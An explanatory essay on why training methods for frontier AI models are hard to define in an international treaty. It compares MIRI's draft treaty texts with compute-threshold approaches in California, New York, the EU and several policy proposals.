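# Why the methods used to build frontier AI models are hard to define in a treaty

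## What AI training methods are and why a treaty would name them

AI training methods are the techniques that developers use to turn data and computing power into a working model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They include ways to design the model, prepare its data and adjust it. Many proposals for an international treaty on advanced AI focus on computing power because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Some proposals would also restrict research into methods.

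The fullest of these comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Anyone drafting such a treaty has to decide what counts as a method, which is hard without some idea of how developers build a model.

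### One model, from raw data to an answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The model is no longer near the frontier, but the company published an unusually full account of how it built it. Other developers follow broadly the same steps.

Developers start with a huge collection of web pages, computer code and other documents, much of it duplicated or junk. Data curation means choosing what to keep, cleaning it and deciding how much of each kind to use. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens (a common word, or a piece of a rare one) and gives each a number, since the model can only calculate with numbers. DeepSeek's resulting dataset contained 14.8 trillion tokens.

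Those numbers pass through a very long calculation. The architecture is the plan for that calculation, specifying which quantities the model combines with which, and in what order. The calculation also uses parameters, or weights, which are numbers inside the model that are set by training and determine how it responds. R1 has 671 billion parameters, but its architecture uses only about 37 billion of them to process any one token, so training and running the model takes far less computation than its size suggests.

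At the start of pre-training, the first and usually the largest training run, the parameters hold random values and the output is gibberish. The training program feeds in a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that really did come next, its error is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to one. Calculus then gives the slope of the error for each parameter: how much the error would change if that parameter moved slightly. The optimiser is the rule that turns slopes into adjustments. The simplest version is

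new value = old value − step size × slope

and the optimisers in real use refine this, for instance by averaging the slope over recent steps. The program repeats the cycle across the whole collection of text. No single chip could hold the model or finish in a lifetime, so a parallelism strategy divides the work among many chips, about 2,000 in DeepSeek's case, and schedules the traffic between them.

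Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb counts six FLOP per active parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the slopes. For R1, that gives 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule leaves out some of the work, and Scher and colleagues use about 4 × 10^24.

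After pre-training, a model is good at continuing a text but unreliable at answering questions. Post-training, which covers any later training run, changes the parameters again. To train R1, DeepSeek had the model write a batch of attempts at each of many maths and coding problems, and a program scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm is the rule that converts such scores into parameter changes. DeepSeek's algorithm made attempts that scored above their batch's average more likely in future, and the others less likely. DeepSeek also used data generation, in which an intermediate version of the model wrote hundreds of thousands of worked solutions and the developers kept the correct ones for further training.

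Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed. When a user types a question, the finished model predicts a token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. This process, called inference, takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer from R1 takes about 7 × 10^13 FLOP, roughly one 45-billionth of what pre-training took. The user can still change the result substantially through prompting, which includes rewording the question, supplying examples or asking the model to check its work. Prompting leaves every parameter unchanged, and the MIRI drafts set the boundary of their definition at this point. Companies also surround models with a scaffold, which is software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts.

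### Why a limit on one input leaks

Computing power, methods and data determine how capable a model becomes. A developer with more chips can apply known methods at a larger scale. Better data or better methods, such as an improved architecture or optimiser, can produce the same result with fewer chips. Developers can also use one input to get more of another. When DeepSeek's intermediate model wrote its own training examples, the company was in effect using computing power to produce data.

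The MIRI proposal shows how better methods would weaken a limit on computing power alone. Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. R1's training run would be about four times the ceiling. If someone found methods that delivered the same capability with a quarter of the computing power, a new R1 would fit under it. That factor of four is the compute-equivalent gain of the better methods. Successive gains multiply, and Scher and colleagues think the halt may need to last for decades. If methods doubled in efficiency every year (an invented rate, for illustration only), ten years would bring a gain of about 1,000, and a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would do what takes 10^27 today.

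Their agreement would allow the ceiling to be lowered repeatedly, but a lower ceiling would be harder to verify. They argue that verification is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their draft therefore lets people keep small groups of chips outside monitored facilities, up to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24, so an unmonitored cluster of that size poses little threat at present. If better methods ever made a run of 10^22 FLOP dangerous, inspectors would have to find clusters small enough to fit in a single rack.

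Parallelism strategies raise a similar concern. A technique for training well across small, scattered groups of chips might prevent inspectors from verifying compliance, even if it doesn't make models more capable. The MIRI proposal therefore also restricts research that would undermine verification.

A treaty that froze training methods but did not limit chips would also fail, because anyone could run a published method on ten times the hardware.

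The case for naming methods in a treaty assumes that methods would keep improving under a limit on computing power. That assumption may not hold, because researchers find out whether a new method works by training models with it, so the limit might also slow their research. How much it would do so is one of the main points in dispute.

### What a definition has to do

FLOPs (floating-point operations) are convenient to write into a treaty because every country defines them the same way, and inspectors can estimate the total from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Training methods have no comparable unit. A new method may be a page of algebra or forty lines of code, and for months it may be known only to the few people who devised it.

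The term the drafters choose has to be clear enough for researchers to tell beforehand whether their work falls under it, and for inspectors to tell afterwards. It has to be broad enough to cover substitute methods, including ones nobody has invented yet, but narrow enough to exclude harmless work. The drafters can easily meet any one of these requirements by giving up on another.

Even when a treaty clearly lists the training methods it bans, one sensible engineering change can make it uncertain whether the ban still applies. Suppose that drafters in 2022 had prohibited proximal policy optimisation, which was then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. It relies on a second model, called a "critic", to estimate how well an attempt is going. DeepSeek's algorithm drops the critic and uses the average score of the batch instead. DeepSeek's researchers introduced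 it as a variant of the old algorithm, but a lawyer defending them against the ban could have argued that removing the critic made it a new method.

A ban on "any technique that improves the performance of an AI system" would clearly cover DeepSeek's algorithm, but it would also cover a hospital's adjustments to its tumour detector and probably many of the methods taught in a university statistics course.

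Scher and colleagues describe their restrictions as narrowly targeted at research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the agreement, though they allow that the list may grow. Targeting research this narrowly requires knowing where it will lead, which the researcher may not know. For example, an optimiser that trains a weather model faster may well train a language model faster too.

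### What governments have agreed so far

No treaty limits AI methods. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Any serious limit would depend on the United States and China, which have only begun to talk.

US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for incidents and to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. In the official texts reproduced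 in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, while China's State Council calls it AI.

Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November talks between China and the US to cover grading AI risks, rules for reporting incidents and bringing more countries into the discussion. It added in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss") that nothing more complicated could follow until the two sides agreed on what a major risk is. Definitions were therefore already an obstacle in talks far less ambitious than a treaty. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, looked forward to sharing methods of testing models and setting up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed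 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side planned to discuss limits on research, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, and that he rejected strong regulation of AI the same day. The most definite result concerned military decisions. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed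 that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue held a separate session in November. Bessent had presented the Shenzhen summit as a way to advance the dialogue, and five days after the summit a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next") still described the next round as set for that month. None of these accounts mentions limits on research or training methods. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist, and nothing reported from Shenzhen suggests that it has appeared since. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

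### Four views on where to draw the line

The debate over methods is still confined to researchers, lawyers and campaigners, who hold roughly four positions. MIRI's researchers want an open-ended definition of restricted research, with an international technical body to interpret it and keep it current. Others would limit computing power rather than methods, because inspectors can detect data centres much more easily. A third group would define a ban by what an AI system can do or what its builders intend it for, regardless of the methods they used. A fourth group opposes any treaty restrictions on AI research.

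## The case for an open-ended definition kept up to date by a technical body

MIRI's researchers base their position on the fact that nobody can list a method that does not exist yet. If a treaty named only the methods in use when governments signed it, a developer could comply and still work on methods it did not name. Scher and colleagues make the same point about the definition of AI. A ban limited to machine learning, in which software learns from data instead of following hand-written rules, might encourage researchers to build another kind of AI that the ban does not cover.

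MIRI has published two treaty texts that rely on an open-ended definition. The book draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website that accompanied the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its authors warn that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. The report draft is part of a report that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 and have since revised. Both texts contain the same definition of "methods used to create frontier models", where frontier models are the most capable of their day, but the research rules built around it differ a good deal.

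### The definition, phrase by phrase

*Article II* of the book draft defines the term as "the broad set of methods used in AI development". That is close to circular, and the word "frontier" has no effect. The definition sets no minimum capability for a model, so it covers an optimiser for a small model as much as one for the largest. The drafters then give examples: architectures, optimisers and training algorithms, parallelism strategies, and techniques for building tokenizers and for curating or generating data. DeepSeek had to make choices about all of these to build R1, so the examples leave no doubt that the definition covers ordinary cases.

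The definition's examples are preceded by "includes but is not limited to" and followed by "other training methods". It therefore covers the algorithm DeepSeek used to replace proximal policy optimisation, whether or not that algorithm counts as a variant of the old one. It also covers a technique that resembles nothing on the list, if people use it to develop AI.

The definition expressly includes post-training. If it were limited to pre-training, it would not cover the reinforcement learning that gave R1 much of its skill at maths and coding. It also counts any further training of a model that predates the treaty as post-training. DeepSeek put R1's parameters online for anyone to download, so rules that covered only new models would leave many people free to improve an old one.

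The definition excludes methods, such as prompting, that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged. This keeps the everyday use of chatbots out of the treaty. The wording is a little loose, because data curation is one of the named methods, yet cleaning a dataset before a model is trained doesn't change a trained model's parameters either. The exclusion is best read as covering what people do with a finished model.

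The definition ends with the sentence "New methods may be created in the future." This imposes no duty, but it could matter in a dispute. A government might argue that treaty terms keep the meaning they had at signing and so exclude any method unknown in 2025. The sentence is evidence that the drafters expected new methods and meant to cover them. They had reason to expect their terms to become outdated. A note to the book draft gives the example of AlphaGo, the 2016 Go-playing program, whose development does not fit neatly into today's scheme of pre-training, post-training and inference.

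A definition this broad is easier to accept because research that falls under it is not automatically illegal. Under the book draft, work on a method becomes restricted research only if it would improve the method, and the technical body then classes it as either controlled or banned. Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to the technical body for review. They must prevent banned research, and they may not fund, host, teach or publish it. A hospital that retrains its tumour detector with a standard optimiser improves the detector but not the optimiser, so its work is not restricted.

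### How the two drafts restrict research

*Article VIII* of the book draft restricts any improvement to the defined methods, however small, that would raise capability or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. This covers an optimiser that saves 1% of the computing power and an architecture that only makes a finished model cheaper to run.

The report draft sets a higher bar, requiring that an improvement "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing power needed to develop general-purpose systems. Scher and colleagues also exempt research on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

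| | Book draft | Report draft |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements to methods | Restricted if they raise capability or efficiency at all | Restricted if they "significantly" raise capability or "dramatically" cut computing power |
| Research on specific applications | No exemption | Exempt unless it advances general capabilities |
| Training across scattered chips | All such methods restricted, along with methods optimised for consumer hardware | Restricted if they would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or if their purpose is to evade the thresholds |
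| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | May start if the technical body does not respond within 30 days | Need approval from US and Chinese inspectors and may use only listed techniques |
| Changes to definitions | Majority vote of a 15-member council | Either the United States or China can veto |

The two qualifying adverbs appear in both the earlier and current versions of the report, so they seem to date from the move from the book draft to the report draft, not from later editing. The book draft and the earlier version of the report also had a separate category for research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. In the current version, Scher and colleagues have replaced that category with a general test for all kinds of AI, which is whether the research would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. A logician who improved a rule-based program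 for finding proofs would be doing restricted research under the book draft, but could carry on under the current report draft unless the work met that test.

These revisions have left the original definition with little effect. Article VIII of the book draft uses the defined term, but Article VIII of the report draft refers instead to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". The definition of the approved-techniques list also omits the term and covers "AI methods and techniques". Prompting is excluded either way because it isn't training. But a developer could now argue that designing a tokenizer or filtering a dataset is preparation for training, not a method of training, which the original definition would have ruled out. The technical body would probably read the two passages together, but restoring the cross-reference would be safer.

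The rule in the book draft is easier to apply than the one in the report draft, because officials need to know only whether a change is an improvement. It would also cover a large share of ordinary academic work in machine learning. The report draft would exempt most of that work, but researchers and officials would have to predict how large an improvement will be, often before anyone has run the experiment. The report draft also gives no figure for "dramatically".

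### A list of permitted methods

Both drafts require approval for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and both set a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, about a fortieth of the computing power that went into R1. Developers must count either the operations they performed or the equivalent number in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so they cannot reduce the total by changing how the chips store numbers. Scher and colleagues describe their figures as best guesses and say they erred on the side of caution, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model.

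The drafts differ in how they treat the runs that need approval. Under the book draft, the developer's government reports the run in advance, hands over all the training code and gives the technical body supervised access to the data. If the technical body does not respond within 30 days, the run may begin. The technical body can extend its review as often as it likes, although governments may appeal against excessive delay. Under the report draft, the run may not begin until inspectors from both the United States and China approve it, as MIRI's *Summary* of the report explains. The developer may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the technical body maintains.

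Under Article VIII, research is lawful unless it falls into a restricted category. The approved-techniques list reverses this default by forbidding any technique in runs above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body lists it. This is MIRI's best answer to the problem of methods that nobody has invented yet. The drafters need to describe only existing methods, which is a finite job, because any new method is forbidden in those runs until it is listed. Scher and colleagues add that an unfamiliar method in a declared run would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research, assuming that inspectors could recognise it.

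People would still argue over whether two methods are the same, but any doubt would now count against the developer. If a company insisted that its new algorithm was only a version of a listed one, and the technical body disagreed or could not tell, the run would not go ahead. The list would need to allow some minor changes, since developers routinely adjust details such as the step size. The book draft allows them by having the technical body approve a set of small modifications before the run begins.

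### A new optimiser under each draft

Suppose a university researcher devises an optimiser that reaches the same error with 30% less computing power. The researcher tests it on small models, in runs of 10^19 FLOP. Each run takes about seven hours on a single H100 at 40% of its rated speed, and all of them are far below any threshold.

Under the book draft, this is restricted research, because optimisers are a named method and any saving counts as a gain in efficiency. If the technical body classed the work as controlled, the researcher could continue under monitoring. If it classed the work as banned, the researcher would have to stop and could not publish. Suppose the work was only controlled, and a company wanted to use the optimiser in a pre-training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The technical body could refuse, but the company could go ahead if the body did not respond within 30 days.

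Under the report draft, the researcher's position depends on whether a 30% saving is "dramatic". That saving is a compute-equivalent gain of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.2 for the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The technical body might well decide that 1.4 is not dramatic. The researcher could then publish the optimiser, and anyone could use it in runs below 10^22 FLOP. The company still could not use it at 5 × 10^23 FLOP unless it persuaded the technical body to add the optimiser to the list, and either the United States or China could veto the addition.

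The list makes up for a weakness in the word "dramatically". The first danger Scher and colleagues describe in their case for restricting research is the steady accumulation of better methods, which has cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. A gain of 1.4 is roughly four months of that progress. If officials judged each discovery separately and looked only for dramatic improvements, they would allow most of the discoveries that make up the trend. Above 10^22 FLOP, the list would stop these discoveries because any new method would be unlisted, however modest the improvement.

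Below 10^22 FLOP, the modest improvements could keep accumulating. Thirteen successive improvements that each cut the computing power needed by 30% would, if they all combined, reduce it by a factor of about 100. A run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would then achieve what takes 10^24 FLOP today. Researchers confined to small experiments might find improvements much more slowly than they do now, but if they didn't, the technical body would have to lower the thresholds or widen the research restrictions. Even a treaty with a list therefore needs a way to change its terms.

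### Who can move the boundary

Most of this work would fall to the Research Controls division of the technical body, to which every member state sends a representative. The division would decide which restricted research is controlled and which is prohibited, and it could modify those categories and the definition of restricted research. It would also answer questions from researchers, companies and governments, which would give people some fair notice under a vague rule. The inventor of the optimiser, for example, could ask whether 30% counts as dramatic before spending a year on it. However, Article VIII sets no deadline for an answer and no voting rule for the division.

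The technical body could test new models that developers had trained within the limits, and under the book draft the results would inform changes to both the research restrictions and the thresholds. National agencies would set up secure channels for people to report restricted methods they had discovered by accident. Those reports would go to the Research Controls division, which might otherwise learn of a discovery long after its inventors had begun to use it.

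The two drafts differ sharply on the Executive Council that sits above the technical body. In the book draft, the council has 15 members, five of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by the other states. If they can't reach consensus on a change within 24 hours, they vote. Ten members make a quorum and a majority of those voting is enough, so six votes could change a definition over the objections of both the United States and China. In the report draft, the council starts with only those two countries. It can act only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

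According to MIRI, the technical body in the report draft can make routine updates to most definitions unless either of the two governments vetoes them. When waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General who heads the body can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. These emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless both governments approve them.

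The routine procedure appears to contain a drafting error. Article VIII says that changes to restricted research must follow the process in Article III. But the report draft's Article III omits Article VIII from the list of articles whose technical definitions the technical body may propose to change, although the book draft includes it. Only the emergency clause there mentions restricted research. The drafters plainly intend the routine power to exist, since Article VIII gives it to the Research Controls division, but a government that disliked a new restriction could argue that no such change may last beyond thirty days without its consent.

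Neither draft requires a formal amendment for changes of this kind, so a government that ratified either text would be accepting a research ban whose scope could grow without a further vote in its legislature. Under the report draft, only the United States and China could block such growth. Both drafts reserve amendments for fundamental matters, such as the purpose of an article. Under the book draft, every member state must accept an amendment, but one recommended by the Executive Council passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days. Under the report draft, the Executive Council decides by consensus. Under both drafts, the member states would also meet every three years to review how the treaty was working.

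### Two vetoes and a fast-moving field

A committee that answers to two rival governments may move more slowly than AI researchers do, and either government could block restrictions on a method that benefits its own companies. Suppose a Chinese laboratory found a way to train highly capable models on ordinary office computers. The Director-General could restrict further work on it at once, but the restriction would lapse after thirty days if China withheld its consent. The United States could do the same if an American company made the discovery.

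Scher and colleagues reply that their structure allows rapid decisions because the technical body can act without first assembling the whole membership, though its decisions can be vetoed. They also argue that the agreement will be most responsive if as few governments as possible have to consent to changes. They think the vetoes reflect where power already lies, since no agreement would work without both countries. Either country could leave on 12 months' notice, so a veto gives it a quicker way to exercise a power it would have anyway.

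This reply is more convincing for the approved-techniques list than for the research restrictions. If the two governments cannot agree to list a technique, developers cannot use it in large runs, and the delay costs them money without making anyone less safe. The vetoes also protect the list from pressure, because a company that persuaded one government would still have to persuade the other. But if the governments cannot agree to restrict a new line of research, the research continues. The office-computer discovery would be especially hard to deal with, because the list applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP and inspectors would be watching large clusters of chips.

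The vetoes give no protection if both governments want looser rules, as they might if companies in each country were pressing to use the same technique. The other member states could not stop them under the report draft, because they have no vote on its council. They could under the book draft, which also limits the search for consensus to 24 hours and so would prevent the kind of deadlock that lets an emergency restriction lapse. However, the book draft might require the United States or China to enforce a definition it had voted against. Neither seems likely to sign on those terms, so the report draft is the more plausible treaty, even though one government could block a response to a dangerous new method.

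## The case for limiting computing power and leaving methods alone

A government that doubts whether any technical body could keep MIRI's definition up to date might prefer a treaty that caps the FLOP in a training run, tracks the chips that perform them, and leaves researchers free to invent any method. Such a treaty would not require drafters to define a method or inspectors to recognise one.

The idea is older than the MIRI drafts. *Taking control* (2023) recommended that governments prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, which it estimated was roughly the size of ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues later chose the same ceiling and added the restrictions on research.

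### Why FLOP is easier to regulate than methods

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most careful defence of FLOP as a legal measure. It concerns domestic regulation, but most of its reasons also apply to a treaty. A developer can calculate how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts, and companies already do this because large runs cost millions of dollars.

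Neither that calculation nor an inspector's estimate, based on the chips used and how long they ran, requires reading the company's code. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing power a customer used without learning anything about the architecture or the data. But MIRI's book draft would require developers to hand over all their training code, a demand that rival governments and their companies would be slow to accept.

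A limit on FLOP is also hard to get around. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computing power used in training and the model's error. A developer who keeps the same methods but uses less computing power therefore gets a worse model. Because large training runs are expensive, a high limit affects only a few rich companies. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million in 2024.

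Heim and Koessler also considered regulating by architecture and training algorithm, and rated that option poorly. Methods have no unit of measurement, sometimes change abruptly, and interact with one another. For example, a certain number of layers may work well with one step size and badly with another. They add that methods have affected capability much less than computing power has. That comparison comes from a period when developers were increasing the computing power in their largest runs about fourfold each year. If a treaty held computing power constant, better methods and data would account for nearly all the remaining progress, however small their share had been before.

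### Two proposals for a ceiling

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; current version March 2025) proposes a worldwide limit of 10^27 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre argues that anyone can copy software and send it across a border at almost no cost, whereas advanced chips are extremely hard to make. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that etch them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the great majority. Governments could therefore enforce an agreed limit through a handful of companies.

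Aguirre's limit is a thousand times MIRI's and would permit a training run 250 times the size of DeepSeek-R1's. Aguirre would also limit how fast a finished system may run to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do. Aguirre says these limits apply largely regardless of how developers build their software, but doesn't expect them to be enough. They are meant to stop runaway superintelligence, so Aguirre would add legal liability and licensing for less extreme systems that could still do great damage.

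Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call their version a "pause button". One of them, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. They say little about where to set the limit and focus on how to make chips obey it. For example, a chip could be licensed for a set number of operations, then stop or slow down until its owner obtained a new licence. They think manufacturers could introduce a basic version through software updates within a year, though a well-funded cheat might defeat it. A sturdier version, which needs hardware that does not exist yet, would seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a small supervising processor that issued a receipt for every intermediate result. Adding up the receipts would give the total FLOP used to produce the finished model.

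They acknowledge that these controls can be evaded. A developer could split one large training run into many small ones, each within its chip's budget. Governments could restrict the connections between chips to prevent large clusters, but researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2025 that they could train comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual communication between chips. A new method has already weakened one of the hardware controls that were meant to make rules about methods unnecessary.

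Neither proposal restricts research into methods in general. The supervising processor in the pause-button proposal could in principle verify a model's architecture, but Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest no rule for it to check. Aguirre goes further, saying in a footnote that it would be wise to forbid "intrinsically dangerous" development, including systems that can improve themselves autonomously. If governments put that ban in a treaty, they would have to define what it covers. For instance, a lawyer could argue either way about whether R1's self-written training examples were self-improvement.

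### Which computation counts

Even a pure compute limit needs one definition that involves methods, because it has to specify which operations count as training. California, New York and the European Union have all had to write such a definition, and theirs differ from each other and from those of Heim and Koessler and of Aguirre.

| | Threshold (FLOP) | Fine-tuning and other later training | Generating training data | Running the finished model |
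|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | Set by regulators | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Counted | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Counted | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | Counted | Counted | Counted, with a separate limit on speed |

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset), reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

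New York's original RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing power to train. It also covered any model made from one of these by knowledge distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, on a larger one's outputs. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), an amendment signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act into line with California's and put off enforcement until January 2027. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed both the cost test and the rule on distillation, so legislators dropped a training method from the definition before anyone had to comply. A small model distilled from a frontier model now escapes the definition unless its own training takes more than 10^26 operations. Aguirre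 would close that gap by adding the operations used to train the larger model to the smaller one's total.

The amended text, as published by the New York State Senate, counts computing for the original run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition lists a few examples followed by a catch-all, as MIRI does, and gives no test for "material". This vagueness does less harm than it would in the MIRI book draft, where a dispute over whether something is a training method can decide whether a researcher may work on it at all. Here, a dispute over whether a new technique is a material modification changes the computing total, often by a small amount.

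Both state laws count only the computing power used to train a model, so they don't need a special exclusion for prompting. Companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company could therefore build an elaborate scaffold around another developer's frontier model and still fall outside the act.

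The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation, includes in this total the computation used for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". It lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) confirms that the act does not count inference, the computation used to run a model in ordinary use. But a developer who prompts a model to write training examples is generating synthetic data, so that computation counts towards the next model's total, even though the same prompting would not count in a chatbot.

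Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For R1, that would be about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission did not have to list any techniques, and the test will apply to ones not yet invented. Its weakness is that modifications that use little computing power can still matter a great deal. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, although fine-tuning typically used only about 1% of the original amount.

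They nevertheless recommend counting only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that later training adds little computation, and that developers fine-tune models so often that recounting each time would be a burden. Legislators in all three places chose to count more than pre-training. Their choice looks better now than it did in 2024, because companies have since begun to use far more computation for reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used for R1.

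### Lowering the limit as methods improve

Supporters of compute limits know that better methods will make any fixed limit less effective, so they propose lowering it over time. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission amend its threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements". Al Ramiah and colleagues would regularly convene an expert panel to monitor a broad set of capability tests. The panel would reduce the limit when a model matched an earlier score with less computing power.

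A panel that adjusted the computing limit according to models' results would not have to define methods. It could respond to an unfamiliar architecture in the same way as to a better optimiser, without knowing what had changed. But it could respond only after somebody had legally trained a model under the old limit, which would be too late if the improvement was large or the developer kept the results quiet.

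Drafters could instead make the limit adjust automatically to better methods by expressing it in "effective compute", which multiplies the FLOP by the gain from those methods. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now. There is no agreed test of performance, and the figure is reliable only after training, so a regulator who adopted it could no longer measure a run in advance.

Lowering the limit brings ever smaller machines under control. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million in computing power, while a run of 10^23 costs about $70,000, which a university department could afford. Cheaper hardware has a similar effect even if the limit doesn't change. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost about $260,000 after a decade. Aguirre accepts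 that the controls might eventually reach individual chips, and that computing power might become "largely irrelevant" as a measure of danger.

Domestic regulators face a dilemma. Heim and Koessler point out that better methods are a reason both to lower a compute threshold, so that it keeps catching models of the same capability, and to raise it, so that it spares start-ups and academics who can now build such models. The drafters of a treaty against superintelligence could not raise the threshold without giving up their purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes a compute limit as the model for such a treaty and says the limit would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

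### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that FLOP is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it might soon be obsolete. She complained, in a passage that Pistillo and Villalobos quote, that many large improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds since they don't contribute to training FLOP".

Heim and Koessler replied later that year that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for, but they conceded much of its substance. Computing power is correlated with a model's error, error with capability, and capability with risk. Each link is loose, so FLOP is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. They expect any further weakening of these links to be gradual. They think a crude measure is good enough for a first filter that picks out the models regulators should examine, after which closer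 tests can determine what precautions a developer must take. All three laws work roughly this way. Crossing the threshold obliges a company to publish, report or assess something, but does not make the model illegal. California's legislators acknowledged the filter's gaps. They wrote in findings reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

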